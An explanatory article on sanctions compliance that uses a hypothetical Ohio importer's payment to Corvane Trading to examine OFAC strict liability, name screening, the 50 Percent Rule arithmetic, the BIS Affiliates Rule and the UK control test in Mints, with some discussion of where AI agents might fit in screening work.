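# Can AI agents comply with strict-liability sanctions law when ownership is unclear?

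## Sanctions law, strict liability and how screening works

Economic sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, companies, governments or countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces most of them. OFAC dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. Some sanctions cover almost all dealings with a country, others cover a government or one sector of an economy, and many target specific parties by name. The main list of names, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), which holds thousands of people and entities along with some ships and aircraft. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list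 and must freeze any property of a listed party that they come to hold. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone inside the country, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches.

In a hypothetical case, a pump importer in Ohio owes $40,000 to Corvane Trading, a parts dealer in Dubai, and instructs its bank to wire the money. Neither Corvane nor the director who signed the invoice is on the SDN List, but a man who is on the list owns 60 percent of Corvane through a holding company. Nobody at the importer or the bank knows this.

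The payment is still illegal. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has not listed the company itself.

A similar case involved a US technology company whose Russian subsidiary took over customer contracts from a bankrupt competitor. One contract named a firm called MMZ Avangard as the end customer. Avangard was not itself on the list, but its majority owner, Almaz-Antey, had been under US sanctions since 2014. The company reviewed the contracts but missed the connection. It paid $1,529,685 in an October 2026 settlement over nine exports, according to *Sanctions Screening*, an account of the case on the compliance blog Governance Authority.

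### Blocking and rejecting

If the bank does discover who owns Corvane, it must block the money rather than simply decline the wire, because a blocked person has an interest in the money. Blocking means moving it into a separate interest-bearing account and letting nobody use or withdraw it without OFAC's authorisation. The bank must report the blocked money within 10 business days, and report it again by the end of September in every year that it still holds the money on 30 June. The importer gets its $40,000 back only if OFAC allows it.

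A bank rejects a payment, a milder step than blocking it, when the law forbids the payment but no blocked person has an interest in the money. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a transfer to an unblocked person in Iran. The bank must refuse the transfer and file a report within 10 business days, but it does not freeze the money, so the sender keeps it.

These duties begin with an instruction to pay. If a customer asks whether he can send money to Cuba, the bank can answer and has nothing to report. Once a customer instructs the bank to pay a blocked person, the bank has to act. OFAC compares this to a bouncing ball, which must be stopped by whoever receives it.

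Blocking is therefore a bad choice for someone who only wants to be careful. A bank that freezes an innocent company's money cannot simply return it. OFAC has a procedure for such errors, called Compliance Release, but it covers only mistaken identity or slips such as typing errors, where no blocked person ever had an interest in the property. OFAC also warns firms not to use the procedure as a substitute for their own controls.

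### Liability without knowledge

Suppose the bank never finds out about the listed owner and the wire goes through. Neither the bank nor the importer knew about the owner, but that makes no difference to civil liability. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, explain that OFAC can impose civil penalties "regardless of knowledge or intent". Lawyers call this strict liability. It is harsh but understandable, because sanctioned owners hide, and punishing only firms that knew would reward firms for not looking.

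In criminal cases, by contrast, prosecutors must show that the person acted willfully or knowingly. For a willful violation, the regulation allows a fine of up to $1,000,000 and up to 20 years in prison, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website of trade rules. Courts accept willful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, in place of actual knowledge. Enzer and colleagues give the example of a firm that knows its payment software deals with poorly vetted parties in risky places and deliberately avoids screening them.

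Strict liability also does not make a fine automatic, and much of sanctions law in practice depends on how OFAC chooses to respond to a violation. It can close the case with no action, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal Finding of Violation without a penalty, or fine the firm. It can also refer the matter to prosecutors.

### What a violation costs

An appendix to the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR) explains how OFAC sets a penalty. The base amount depends on whether the case was egregious and whether the firm reported itself. The table shows the four possible base amounts and what each would be for the Corvane payment.

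| | Firm disclosed voluntarily | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850. Corvane: $20,000 | The "applicable schedule amount", up to $377,700. Corvane: $50,000 |
| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum. Corvane: $188,850 | The statutory maximum. Corvane: $377,700 |

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most OFAC programmes, the statutory maximum penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar amount normally rises with inflation every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the price data used in the formula.

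The schedule amount rises in steps with the value of the transaction. It is $1,000 for a transaction under $1,000, $10,000 for one under $10,000, and then $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 for transactions below each of those sums. Transactions of $200,000 or more carry the full $377,700. A firm whose software makes many small payments can therefore face a larger base penalty than one that sends the same total in a single payment. A hundred wires of $1,000 each produce a base penalty of $1 million, while a single wire of $100,000 produces one of $200,000.

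An "egregious" violation is a particularly serious one that calls for a strong response. OFAC's director or deputy director decides whether a case qualifies, giving most weight to whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly and to how much it knew or had reason to know. Knowledge doesn't affect whether the importer broke the law, but it largely determines whether the starting point is $50,000 or $377,700. "Reason to know" is broad and covers what a firm should have learned from all readily available information with reasonable diligence.

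The discount for voluntary disclosure is easy to lose. The firm must notify OFAC before, or at the same time as, OFAC or another government agency discovers the violation. If another bank handling the importer's wire blocks it and files the required report, the importer's own disclosure no longer counts as voluntary, even if the importer did not know about the report. OFAC opened an online portal for disclosures in February 2026 and generally expects a detailed report within 180 days of the first notice, according to Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026).

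OFAC adjusts the base amount up or down using eleven general factors. Concealment, ignored warning signs, managers' involvement and a large benefit to the sanctioned party all increase the penalty. OFAC also expects more of a large, sophisticated firm than of a small one. Promptly fixing the problem and having a sound compliance programme at the time of the violation count in the firm's favour, and OFAC considers whether the conduct supported humanitarian work. A first violation generally brings a reduction of up to 25 percent, and substantial cooperation by a firm that did not disclose voluntarily brings a reduction of 25 to 40 percent.

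A settlement with IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, shows how OFAC calculates a penalty. IPI had handled a sanctioned Russian investor's money 51 times. OFAC (2025) found the case non-egregious and not voluntarily disclosed, which gave a base penalty of $14,356,690. It counted three things against IPI: the firm had reason to know whose money it was handling, it was sophisticated, and its conduct harmed US policy on Russia. OFAC also gave IPI credit for a clean five-year record and for cooperation that started badly but improved. IPI paid $11,485,352, which is 20 percent below the base.

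Outside lawyers had told IPI that it did not need to block the account. OFAC replied that expert advice can help a firm comply but does not absolve it. A compliance programme does not absolve a firm either. Even if the Ohio importer had an excellent programme, paying Corvane would still be a violation, though the penalty would probably be lower.

### From payment to alert

The usual way to avoid breaching sanctions is screening, which means comparing customers and payments with sanctions lists to find possible matches. Banks typically follow the steps below, though details vary.

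Screening begins when a person or program records the payee, the payee's bank, the address, the country and the purpose of the payment. Any name left out of the record is not screened. Timing also matters. Governance Authority describes a freight forwarder that paid $175,015 after it screened a Chinese equipment manufacturer only when the machine was about to ship, because its policy never set a time for the check.

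Software then compares the recorded names with the lists. A typical entry for an Iranian man in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) gives his name in Latin and Arabic letters, his date and place of birth, his nationality, and his national identity number. The first pass usually compares only names, though. Because a name can be spelled in many ways, the software gives each pair of names a similarity score instead of requiring an exact match. If the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen, the software raises an alert, which is a possible match that someone must clear or escalate.

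This small example uses a simple rule to score how closely two names match. The score is 100 × (1 − *e*/*n*), where *e* is the number of letters one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other, and *n* is the number of letters in the longer name. The example has an invented listed man, Dmitri Veslenko, and six incoming payments.

| Name on the payment | Is he the listed man? | Letters changed | Score |
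|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri Veslenko | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Dmitri Vasilenko | No | 2 | 87 |
| Dmytro Veslenko | Yes | 2 | 86 |
| Dmitri Pavlenko | No | 3 | 79 |
| Dimitry Weslenco | Yes | 4 | 73 |
| Dmitri Kovalenko | No | 4 | 73 |

With the threshold at 90, the bank stops one of the three payments to the listed man and none involving innocent customers. The two payments that go through are misses. At 85, the bank stops two of his three payments, but it also stops a payment involving Mr Vasilenko. That is a false positive, an alert about someone who is not sanctioned. At 70, the bank stops all three payments to the listed man but also has false positives for all three innocent men.

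No threshold works well here, because Mr Vasilenko scores higher than the listed man does under the spelling "Dmytro". Any threshold low enough to catch the listed man under that spelling also stops the payment to Mr Vasilenko. Commercial software uses better measures than counting letters, and a date of birth would tell these men apart, but a bank that relies on a score always has to choose between missing more listed people and stopping more payments to others. The table also makes a low threshold look better than it would in practice, because half of the payments in it go to the listed man. In real traffic almost none do, so lowering the threshold mostly stops payments to people with similar names, such as Pavlenko and Kovalenko.

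In first-level review, a junior analyst compares the details of an alert and closes the obvious false positives. The analyst escalates, or passes up, anything they cannot settle to second-level review, where a specialist has more authority and time and can ask the customer for documents. At the end, someone releases the payment, rejects it, or blocks the money.

Neither Corvane Trading's name nor its director's resembles any name on the SDN List, so the same screening process raises no alert at a threshold of 90, and almost certainly none at 70. Name screening fails whatever threshold the bank sets, because the payment is illegal due to Corvane's ownership, which is recorded in a shareholder register that nobody has given the software. Somebody has to find out who owns the company to identify the payment as illegal.

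### OFAC's steps for checking a match

OFAC's FAQ 5, which the agency rewrote in September 2026, lists six steps for handling an alert.

The reviewer first checks which list the alert came from. Screening tools often include lists from other agencies, such as the FBI's Most Wanted, and OFAC gives no guidance on those. The reviewer then identifies the kind of sanctions problem, which may involve a name on an OFAC list, a sanctioned country or government, or an unlisted company that is blocked because of its owners.

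If it is a name, the reviewer goes on to the third step and judges how good the match is. The reviewer compares the full list entry with everything known about the customer, and asks for a birth certificate, a driving licence or company registration papers if that information is not enough. A match on a surname alone is weak, as is a match on an address alone, since many companies can share an address. OFAC says that many potential matches turn out to be false positives, such as a person or company whose name resembles that of a listed ship. If the reviewer "can reasonably determine the match is not valid", in OFAC's words, the payment may go ahead.

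When several details match, such as a full name and a date of birth, the fourth step is to decide whether the match is valid and whether a licence or exemption permits the payment anyway. Fifth, the firm decides whether to block or reject the payment. Sixth, it reports within 10 business days and records how it reached its conclusion. The regulations require firms to keep transaction records for 10 years. OFAC chose that period to match the time limit for bringing certain cases, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025).

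In the old FAQ 5, OFAC told firms to phone its hotline if they found a number of similarities. The new version lists a hotline for questions about the guidance, but OFAC now states that it does not confirm potential matches or false positives. The firm has to make a "risk-based" decision itself and accept the consequences.

OFAC also gives several paragraphs of practical advice on possible name matches but less on alerts about unlisted companies blocked through their owners, which is Corvane's case. For these alerts, OFAC suggests that the reviewer consider escalating to a supervisor or the compliance department before acting, and points to its regulations and its answers on the 50 Percent Rule. This is sensible advice for a junior analyst but less helpful to the supervisor.

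### Where an AI agent fits

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent could work at almost any point in this process. It could read the importer's invoice and fill in the payment form, or search company registers for Corvane's shareholders. It could do first-level review, which is repetitive and where most alerts are false. It could also initiate payments itself, if given a company wallet and told to pay suppliers on time. Enzer and colleagues say existing services already let agents hold and spend digital money within limits that a user sets. They expect the authorities to look first to whoever deployed the agent.

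OFAC's older advice, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, notes that software will flag innocent transactions, and that this is where "human intervention becomes critical". An agent given first-level review would do the job that OFAC assumed a person would do. Enzer and colleagues recommend building agents that pause when something looks suspicious, record their reasoning and escalate certain cases to a human. They warn that enforcers may treat the lack of such a mechanism as a sign of inadequate controls.

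But an agent still has to recognise which cases to escalate. The ownership threshold is a number, but the standards around it, such as "reasonably determine", "risk-based" and "reason to know", require judgement. Even the idea of a blocked person's interest in property is imprecise, because OFAC looks past legal form to "practical and economic realities". An agent holding the Corvane invoice has to decide how much searching is enough, and what to conclude when the holding company's shareholders are not public. If it pays and is wrong, the firm is liable however careful the search was. Stopping every payment it cannot fully trace harms honest suppliers with opaque paperwork, and banks that reason this way sometimes drop whole classes of customer, a practice known as de-risking.

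## The 50 Percent Rule, worked through as a calculation

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014) sets out the current form of the 50 Percent Rule, which makes Corvane Trading off limits. OFAC reasons that blocked persons who together own at least half of a company, directly or indirectly, have an interest in everything the company owns.

The words "in total" date from 13 August 2014. *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2014) explains that OFAC's earlier guidance, from February 2008, did not combine the stakes of different blocked persons. If two blocked persons each held 25 percent of a company, the company was not blocked, because neither owned half. Such a company is now blocked. OFAC uses the same numbers in FAQ 399, and it adds the stakes together even if it listed the two owners under different sanctions programmes. A firm therefore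 needs to know about all the shareholders at once and can no longer check one suspicious owner at a time.

OFAC issued FAQs 398 to 402 on the same day as the new guidance, and its *Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interest in Property are Blocked* (2017) collects them. FAQ 401 explains what it means to own something "indirectly". If blocked persons own at least half of an intermediate company, all the shares that company holds count toward the 50 percent threshold. Otherwise, none of them do.

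### The procedure

The rule can be carried out in three steps:

1. Start a set containing everyone on the SDN List.
2. For each company outside the set, add up the percentages of it that members of the set own. If the total is 50 or more, put the company in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds no company.

Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be the percentage of company *j* that *i* owns, and let *B* be the set of parties identified as blocked so far. Company *j* joins *B* if the sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) over every *i* in *B* is at least 50. The procedure ends because the number of companies is finite. The order of checking doesn't affect the result, because a company's total can only rise as *B* grows.

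Suppose the listed man owns all of the holding company, which owns 60 percent of Corvane. He owns no Corvane shares directly, so Corvane's total starts at zero. The holding company joins the set on the first pass, which raises Corvane's total to 60 percent, and Corvane joins on the second.

In the third of OFAC's five examples in FAQ 401, blocked person X owns part of company B both directly and through company A. X owns 10 percent of B and 50 percent of A, and A owns another 40 percent of B.

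| Pass | In the set at the start | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 50, so A joins | 10 |
| 2 | X, A | Already in | 10 + 40 = 50, so B joins |
| 3 | X, A, B | Already in | Already in |

Company B is blocked, although X's economic share of it is only 30 percent. That share is the part of B's profits that would reach X if every company paid out everything it earned. X would get 10 percent directly and, through A, half of A's 40 percent. But the rule counts all of A's 40 percent, because A is itself blocked, and this brings the total to 50 percent. Kharon, which sells ownership data, says this arithmetic "resets" at each level.

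The next table applies the procedure to all five of OFAC's examples and to two more chains. The "counted stake" is the total used to decide whether the last company in each structure is blocked.

| Structure | Counted stake | X's economic share | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B | 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| Example 2: X owns 50% of A and 50% of B, each of which owns 25% of C | 50% of C | 25% | Yes |
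| Example 3: X owns 50% of A and 10% of B, A owns 40% of B | 50% of B | 30% | Yes |
| Example 4: X owns 50% of A and 25% of B, each of which owns 25% of C | 25% of C | 18.75% | No |
| Example 5: X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, each of which owns 50% of C | 0% of C | 25% | No |
| Broken chain: X owns 100% of A, A owns 49% of B, B owns 100% of C | 0% of C | 49% | No |
| Chain of halves: X owns 50% of A, A 50% of B, B 50% of C, C 50% of D | 50% of D | 6.25% | Yes |

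X has the same economic share, 25 percent, in examples 1 and 5, but only the first company is blocked, so no cut-off based on economic share could reproduce the rule. Software that multiplied percentages down the chain to calculate X's share of the profits would make mistakes in both directions. In the broken chain, X is entitled to almost half of C's profits, but C is not blocked because the chain breaks at the 49 percent link. D is blocked in the chain of halves even though X is entitled to only a sixteenth of its profits.

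The rule makes some sense, because someone who holds half of a company can often stop it from doing things he dislikes, so it is reasonable to treat its shares in other companies as his. It is also convenient, since a firm that knows which of a company's direct shareholders are blocked can ignore the owners further up the chain. But it produces some odd results near the threshold.

### How one share can block a whole group

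Suppose X owns 499 of a holding company's 1,000 shares, and the holding company wholly owns 40 operating companies. None of the 41 companies is blocked. If X buys one more share, all 41 become blocked at once, and an American customer who pays any of them breaks the law.

Blocked ownership can reach 50 percent without X buying any shares. If the holding company buys back two shares from other investors and cancels them, X has 499 of the remaining 998, which is exactly half. OFAC could also list another investor who owns a single share, which would bring the blocked owners' combined stake to 500 of 1,000.

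A database that rounds percentages to whole numbers would record X's original 49.9 percent as 50, and software relying on it would wrongly stop payments to all 41 companies. Ownership data therefore needs a date and either decimal percentages or, better still, share counts.

What the percentage should measure is also sometimes unclear. In the 2014 guidance, OFAC refers to a "50 percent or greater interest" but does not explain how to treat a company with several classes of share. A sanctioned founder might hold 30 percent of a company's capital and 60 percent of its votes. Since OFAC distinguishes ownership from control, the votes alone probably don't block the company, but neither the guidance nor FAQs 398 to 402 settle this.

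### What a company register leaves out

The calculation needs exact percentages, which public registers often lack. In Britain, for example, most companies must report their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the national company registry, which publishes the information. These are people who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the directors, or otherwise have significant influence.

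However, the register gives shareholdings in bands. Schedule 2 of *The Register of People with Significant Control Regulations 2016* (2016) sets three: more than 25 percent but not more than 50, more than 50 but less than 75, and 75 or more. A holding of exactly 50 percent therefore falls in the lowest band.

This is a problem because exactly 50 percent is a common holding. The British government's guidance, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), begins with the example of a company that two people own equally. If one of them were on the SDN List, the company would be blocked, but that person's shareholding would appear in the same band as a 26 percent stake, which would not block the company by itself.

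Sometimes the bands are enough to show that a company is blocked. A listed person in either of the upper bands owns more than half of it. Two listed people in the lowest band are also enough, since each holds more than 25 percent and together they hold more than 50. But if each holds exactly 25 percent, as in FAQ 399, neither shareholding is large enough to put its owner on the register. The 2014 change was meant to catch this situation, but someone relying on the British register could miss it.

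The register leaves other gaps:

- If British company A belongs to British company B, which belongs to company C, A reports only B. A researcher has to look up each company in turn to reach the person at the top.
- A foreign parent company cannot appear as a controlling entity unless its voting shares trade on one of certain approved markets.
- Companies whose own voting shares trade on those markets are exempt, because other disclosure rules apply to them.
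- A company that takes reasonable steps may still fail to identify its controller, in which case it files a notice about the state of its search.
- The named shareholder may be a nominee, who holds the shares on someone else's behalf.

A company's register of members (its list of shareholders) can fill in some of the missing numbers, so a careful reviewer would ask for it whenever a listed person appears in the lowest band. The register does not show whether a shareholder is a nominee.

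### Working with unknown shareholders

The calculation is still useful with incomplete data if "unknown" is a possible answer. The reviewer can run the procedure twice, first assuming that all unidentified shareholders are innocent and that each listed person holds the least the records allow, then assuming that all unidentified shareholders are blocked and that each listed person holds the most the records allow. If a company joins the set in both runs, it is blocked. If it joins in neither, the rule does not block it. If it joins only in the second, its status is unknown.

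Suppose the reviewer knows that the holding company owns 60 percent of Corvane and that a local engineer, who is not on any list, owns the other 40 percent. Nobody knows who owns the holding company. Corvane's total is 0 in the first run and 60 in the second, so the answer is unknown.

If the engineer held 51 percent instead, blocked ownership could total at most 49 percent and the reviewer could stop. A reviewer can clear a company under the 50 Percent Rule by finding unblocked owners of more than half of it, without identifying the other shareholders. This can save a lot of searching, but the conclusion holds only if the engineer really owns the shares and is not acting as someone's nominee.

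A short program can do the arithmetic perfectly. An AI agent is more useful for collecting the shareholdings and linking records that refer to the same company, a skill that researchers have tested separately. The agent should not treat a blank in the ownership records as a zero. A system that reports only "blocked" or "not blocked" will make this mistake with Corvane, because the first run alone gives "not blocked".

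### Companies that own each other

Complete and accurate shareholding records don't always give a clear answer. Suppose company P has two shareholders, X with 30 percent and company Q with 70 percent, and P owns all of Q. No one else has a stake in either company, so X is ultimately the only person who owns them.

At the start, only X is in the set. P's total is 30 and Q's is 0, so the procedure stops without adding either company. If we instead start by assuming that both are blocked, both totals are 100, and the rule blocks both companies. Circular ownership can therefore have two answers consistent with the rule, and the three-step procedure always gives the one with fewer blocked companies.

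None of OFAC's five examples involves circular ownership. OFAC seems unlikely to accept "not blocked" here, since X is the only person who stands to gain from either company. Software should look for such loops and pass them to a human reviewer instead of reporting the result of the calculation.

### Trusts

Trusts cause a different difficulty because they have no shares. In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others, called beneficiaries. Suppose the listed man has put Corvane's holding company into a trust. A lawyer, as trustee, is the registered owner of every share. The man's daughter is the beneficiary, and the man can replace the trustee whenever he likes. If the lawyer is not on the SDN List, the calculation comes to zero.

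That total does not determine whether the man still has an interest in the property. Under the 2014 guidance, blocked property includes interests "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and future and contingent interests also count. For example, a right to get the company back if his daughter dies might be enough. In its March 2026 advisory on sham transactions, OFAC describes a trust structure that it treated as a sham. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), summarising the advisory, tells firms to block and report property if a sanctioned person "retains any interest" in it.

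Registers don't help much here. According to *Register of People with Significant Control*, a trust cannot appear on the British register as a controlling entity because it is a legal arrangement, not a legal entity. The company instead reports the trustees and anyone else who has significant influence over the trust. A beneficiary with no say in how the trust is run does not have to be listed.

An agent that finds a trust in an ownership chain therefore needs the trust deed, or at least needs to know who set up the trust, who benefits from it and who can change its terms.

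### Sales before and after a listing

FAQ 402 deals with owners who sell after OFAC has listed them. If the sale brings their combined stake below 50 percent, the company is no longer automatically blocked. The sale must take place entirely outside US jurisdiction and involve no US person, because OFAC does not recognise an unlicensed transfer of property that a US person should have frozen.

The sale does not release money that is already frozen. Suppose a bank blocks the importer's $40,000 in March and the holding company then sells most of its Corvane shares to an unconnected buyer, keeping a 20 percent stake. The 50 Percent Rule does not block a new payment to Corvane in May, but the March payment stays frozen until OFAC issues a licence or takes the man off its list. He had an interest in that payment when the bank blocked it, and OFAC does not recognise the later transfer of that interest.

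If several blocked persons together own half of a company, the money is also unblocked when OFAC delists enough of them to bring the total below 50 percent. A sale that lowers the total by the same amount does not unblock it. A bank therefore can't decide what to do with money it already holds from today's shareholdings alone. The bank also needs to know who owned the company when it received the money, and why the total later changed.

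Sales made just before a listing are harder to judge. The owner is not yet blocked and is generally free to sell. If the sale is real, his stake is gone by the time OFAC lists him. But an owner who expects to be listed has an obvious reason to transfer shares on paper to a relative or business partner and keep the benefits. The new shareholder is not on any list, so the company passes the 50 percent test.

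In FAQ 402, OFAC tells firms to check that any supposed sale "in fact occurred" and was not a sham. The March 2026 advisory supplements that FAQ with factors to consider. The warning signs Nixon Peabody lists include transfers close to the date of a listing, the use of family members or other proxies, and deals on terms that unrelated parties would not have agreed to. A reviewer therefore needs to know when the shares changed hands, who bought them and what the buyer paid, but of these, a current shareholder list shows only the buyer's name.

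### Control without ownership

A person can also run a company while owning little or none of it. OFAC says in FAQ 398 that the 50 Percent Rule does not block such a company, because the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". Suppose the listed man owned 30 percent of Corvane, chose its directors and gave them their orders. If no other blocked person held shares, Corvane would not be automatically blocked. Britain, by contrast, treats control as a separate test.

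Paying Corvane in that situation would still be risky. OFAC urges caution with companies that a blocked person controls or holds a significant minority stake in, and it can add a company to the SDN List because a blocked person controls it. Some programmes, such as the one on Cuba, also block certain companies without listing them, for reasons that can include control.

The listed man might also take part in the deal himself. Under FAQ 400, when a blocked executive acts for a company that is not blocked, US persons may not sign a contract that he has signed on the company's behalf, or process transactions that involve him. The 2014 guidance also bars them from dealing with a blocked person through an intermediary, so the payment would be illegal if Corvane were passing the money on to him. A total of 30 percent means only that the 50 Percent Rule does not block Corvane. The importer still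 has to check who signed the contract and where the money is going.

OFAC's call for caution is hard to turn into a decision because OFAC does not forbid the payment, define a "significant" minority stake, or explain how much checking would be enough. An agent could treat every minority stake as forbidden, which would harm lawful companies, or treat anything below 50 percent as safe, which OFAC specifically warns against.

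### The export-control version

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of American goods and technology, issued a more specific instruction for cases where the ownership percentage is unknown. Exporters generally need a licence to supply certain items to foreign parties on its Entity List. BIS had previously applied these restrictions only to the listed party and its branches, so a legally separate subsidiary escaped them unless BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new companies.

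BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. BIS copied OFAC's threshold and its method of adding stakes. In its worked example, listed companies A and B own 35 and 15 percent of company C, for a total of 50 percent, so C is restricted. C owns half of company D, so D is restricted as well. The rule also covered owners on BIS's separate list of military end users and some owners on the SDN List.

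Liability under the Affiliates Rule is strict, and BIS acknowledged that ownership is often opaque, so it added a warning called Red Flag 29. An exporter who knows that a foreign company has a listed owner must find out how much of the company that owner holds. If it can't, the exporter must get any licence that a sale to the listed owner would require, unless an exception applies. The application must describe the exporter's research and explain why it failed. If BIS then determines that listed parties own less than half of the company, it returns the application and tells the exporter that no licence is needed.

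| What the firm knows | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | BIS's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Listed owners hold at least 50% | The company is blocked | The exporter needs a licence if a sale to the listed owner would require one |
| Listed owners hold a known share below 50% | Not automatically blocked, but OFAC urges caution | Not automatically restricted, but a significant share calls for more checks |
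| A listed owner holds an unknown share | The firm should investigate, with no set rule if it finds nothing | The exporter must establish the share or get any necessary licence |
| No listed owner is known | The firm should investigate and is liable if wrong | The exporter should investigate and is liable if wrong |

The two systems differ most in the third row. When the ownership percentage is unknown, OFAC leaves the firm to make a risk-based decision, though in 2017 it invited firms to send in the facts of a particular case. BIS tells the firm to stop and apply, which is much easier to build into an AI agent because the next step is definite.

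But it could harm honest companies, and it would not solve the Corvane case. Licences can be difficult to get because BIS normally refuses applications to supply some listed parties. An honest company with one small listed shareholder could lose American suppliers just because it cannot document the size of that stake. Red Flag 29 applies only if the exporter already knows of a listed owner, and the instruction covers owners on BIS's two lists but not those on the SDN List. The Ohio importer does not know of any listed owner, so it would be in the last row of the table, where the BIS rule leaves it in much the same position as OFAC's rule does.

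The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China.

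As of early December 2026, the BIS rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Its text may change, because BIS has not yet considered the public comments and says it will do so in future rulemaking. Kharon notes that exporters can still get into trouble during the suspension by supplying an unlisted subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent. The suspension does not affect OFAC's 50 Percent Rule.

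## The British control test: Mints and Litasco

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule does not block Corvane Trading if the listed man runs it but owns only 30 percent. If he were on the UK's sanctions list, British law would freeze Corvane's assets, because a British asset freeze covers every entity a listed person owns or controls.

Under regulation 7 of the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, a listed person ("P") owns or controls a company if either of two conditions is met. Other UK sanctions regulations use much the same wording. The first condition is that P holds, directly or indirectly, more than 50 percent of the company's shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of its board. The second, usually called the control test, is that it is reasonable to expect that P could, "if P chose to", have the company's affairs run as P wishes "in most cases or in significant respects,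 by whatever means".

The first condition also differs from OFAC's rule. A stake of exactly half is not enough in the UK, and the UK does not generally add up the stakes of separate listed persons. The government is considering changing both points, according to HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026). The table assumes that the same people are on both countries' lists.

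| Company | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| One listed person holds exactly 50% | Blocked | Depends on control |
| Two listed persons hold 30% each | Blocked | Depends on control |
| A listed founder holds 30% of the capital and 60% of the votes | Unclear | Frozen |
| A listed person holds no shares, but the directors follow his orders | Not automatically blocked | Frozen |

### Strict liability in Britain

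Civil penalties in the UK became strict on 15 June 2022, when a change made by the Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022 took effect. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, had to show that a firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaking them. OFSI now needs to show only that a breach more likely than not happened. A criminal conviction still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect, and can bring up to seven years in prison, according to OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*

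A firm can therefore pay a large fine without having committed an offence. In *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the High Court judge called this "somewhat unfair (if not Kafkaesque)", though he could see why Parliament wanted firms to try hard. The maximum fine at the time was the greater of £1 million and half the value of the funds. As in the United States, researching control properly doesn't undo a breach, but OFSI may reduce the penalty if the firm did so, for example by looking for informal influence as well as shareholdings and by questioning the company directly.

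### Mints: a president and every company in Russia

The best-known case on the control test is *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2023. Two Russian banks were suing Boris Mints and three other members of his family in London for about $850 million. The banks alleged that the family had conspired with the banks' representatives to replace loans with worthless or nearly worthless bonds. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Britain added one of the banks, Otkritie, to its sanctions list. It did not list the other, National Bank Trust, but Russia's central bank owned 99 percent of it, and Britain had listed both President Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina.

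Russia's National Bank Trust was suing the Mints family. The family argued that Putin and Nabiullina controlled the bank, and that an English court could not lawfully give judgment for a bank under an asset freeze. As defendants, they had the most to gain from a wide reading of the sanctions.

At first instance, Mrs Justice Cockerill had decided that control through political office did not count. She worried that every company in Russia might otherwise be under sanctions. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Sir Julian Flaux, with whom the other two judges agreed, found nothing in the regulation to exclude political power. He accepted the family's phrase that a person controls a company when he "calls the shots", and accepted that Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia" as a result. He blamed the government for listing Putin without thinking through the consequences, and thought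 only ministers and Parliament could fix the problem.

Taken literally, this meant that a British customer who paid any Russian company, even a small private bakery, might be breaking the law. Ten days later the Foreign Office said it was considering the judgment's impact (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *UK sanctions control*, 2023).

But the remark did not bind later courts. An English court must follow the reasoning that a higher court needed to reach its decision, but the higher court's other remarks on the law are *obiter dicta*, which can persuade but not bind. The Court of Appeal had already held that English courts may give judgment even for a listed person, and that OFSI could license the related legal costs, so the banks won whether or not Putin controlled one of them. Flaux said so, and discussed control only because the lawyers had argued it fully and it mattered to other cases.

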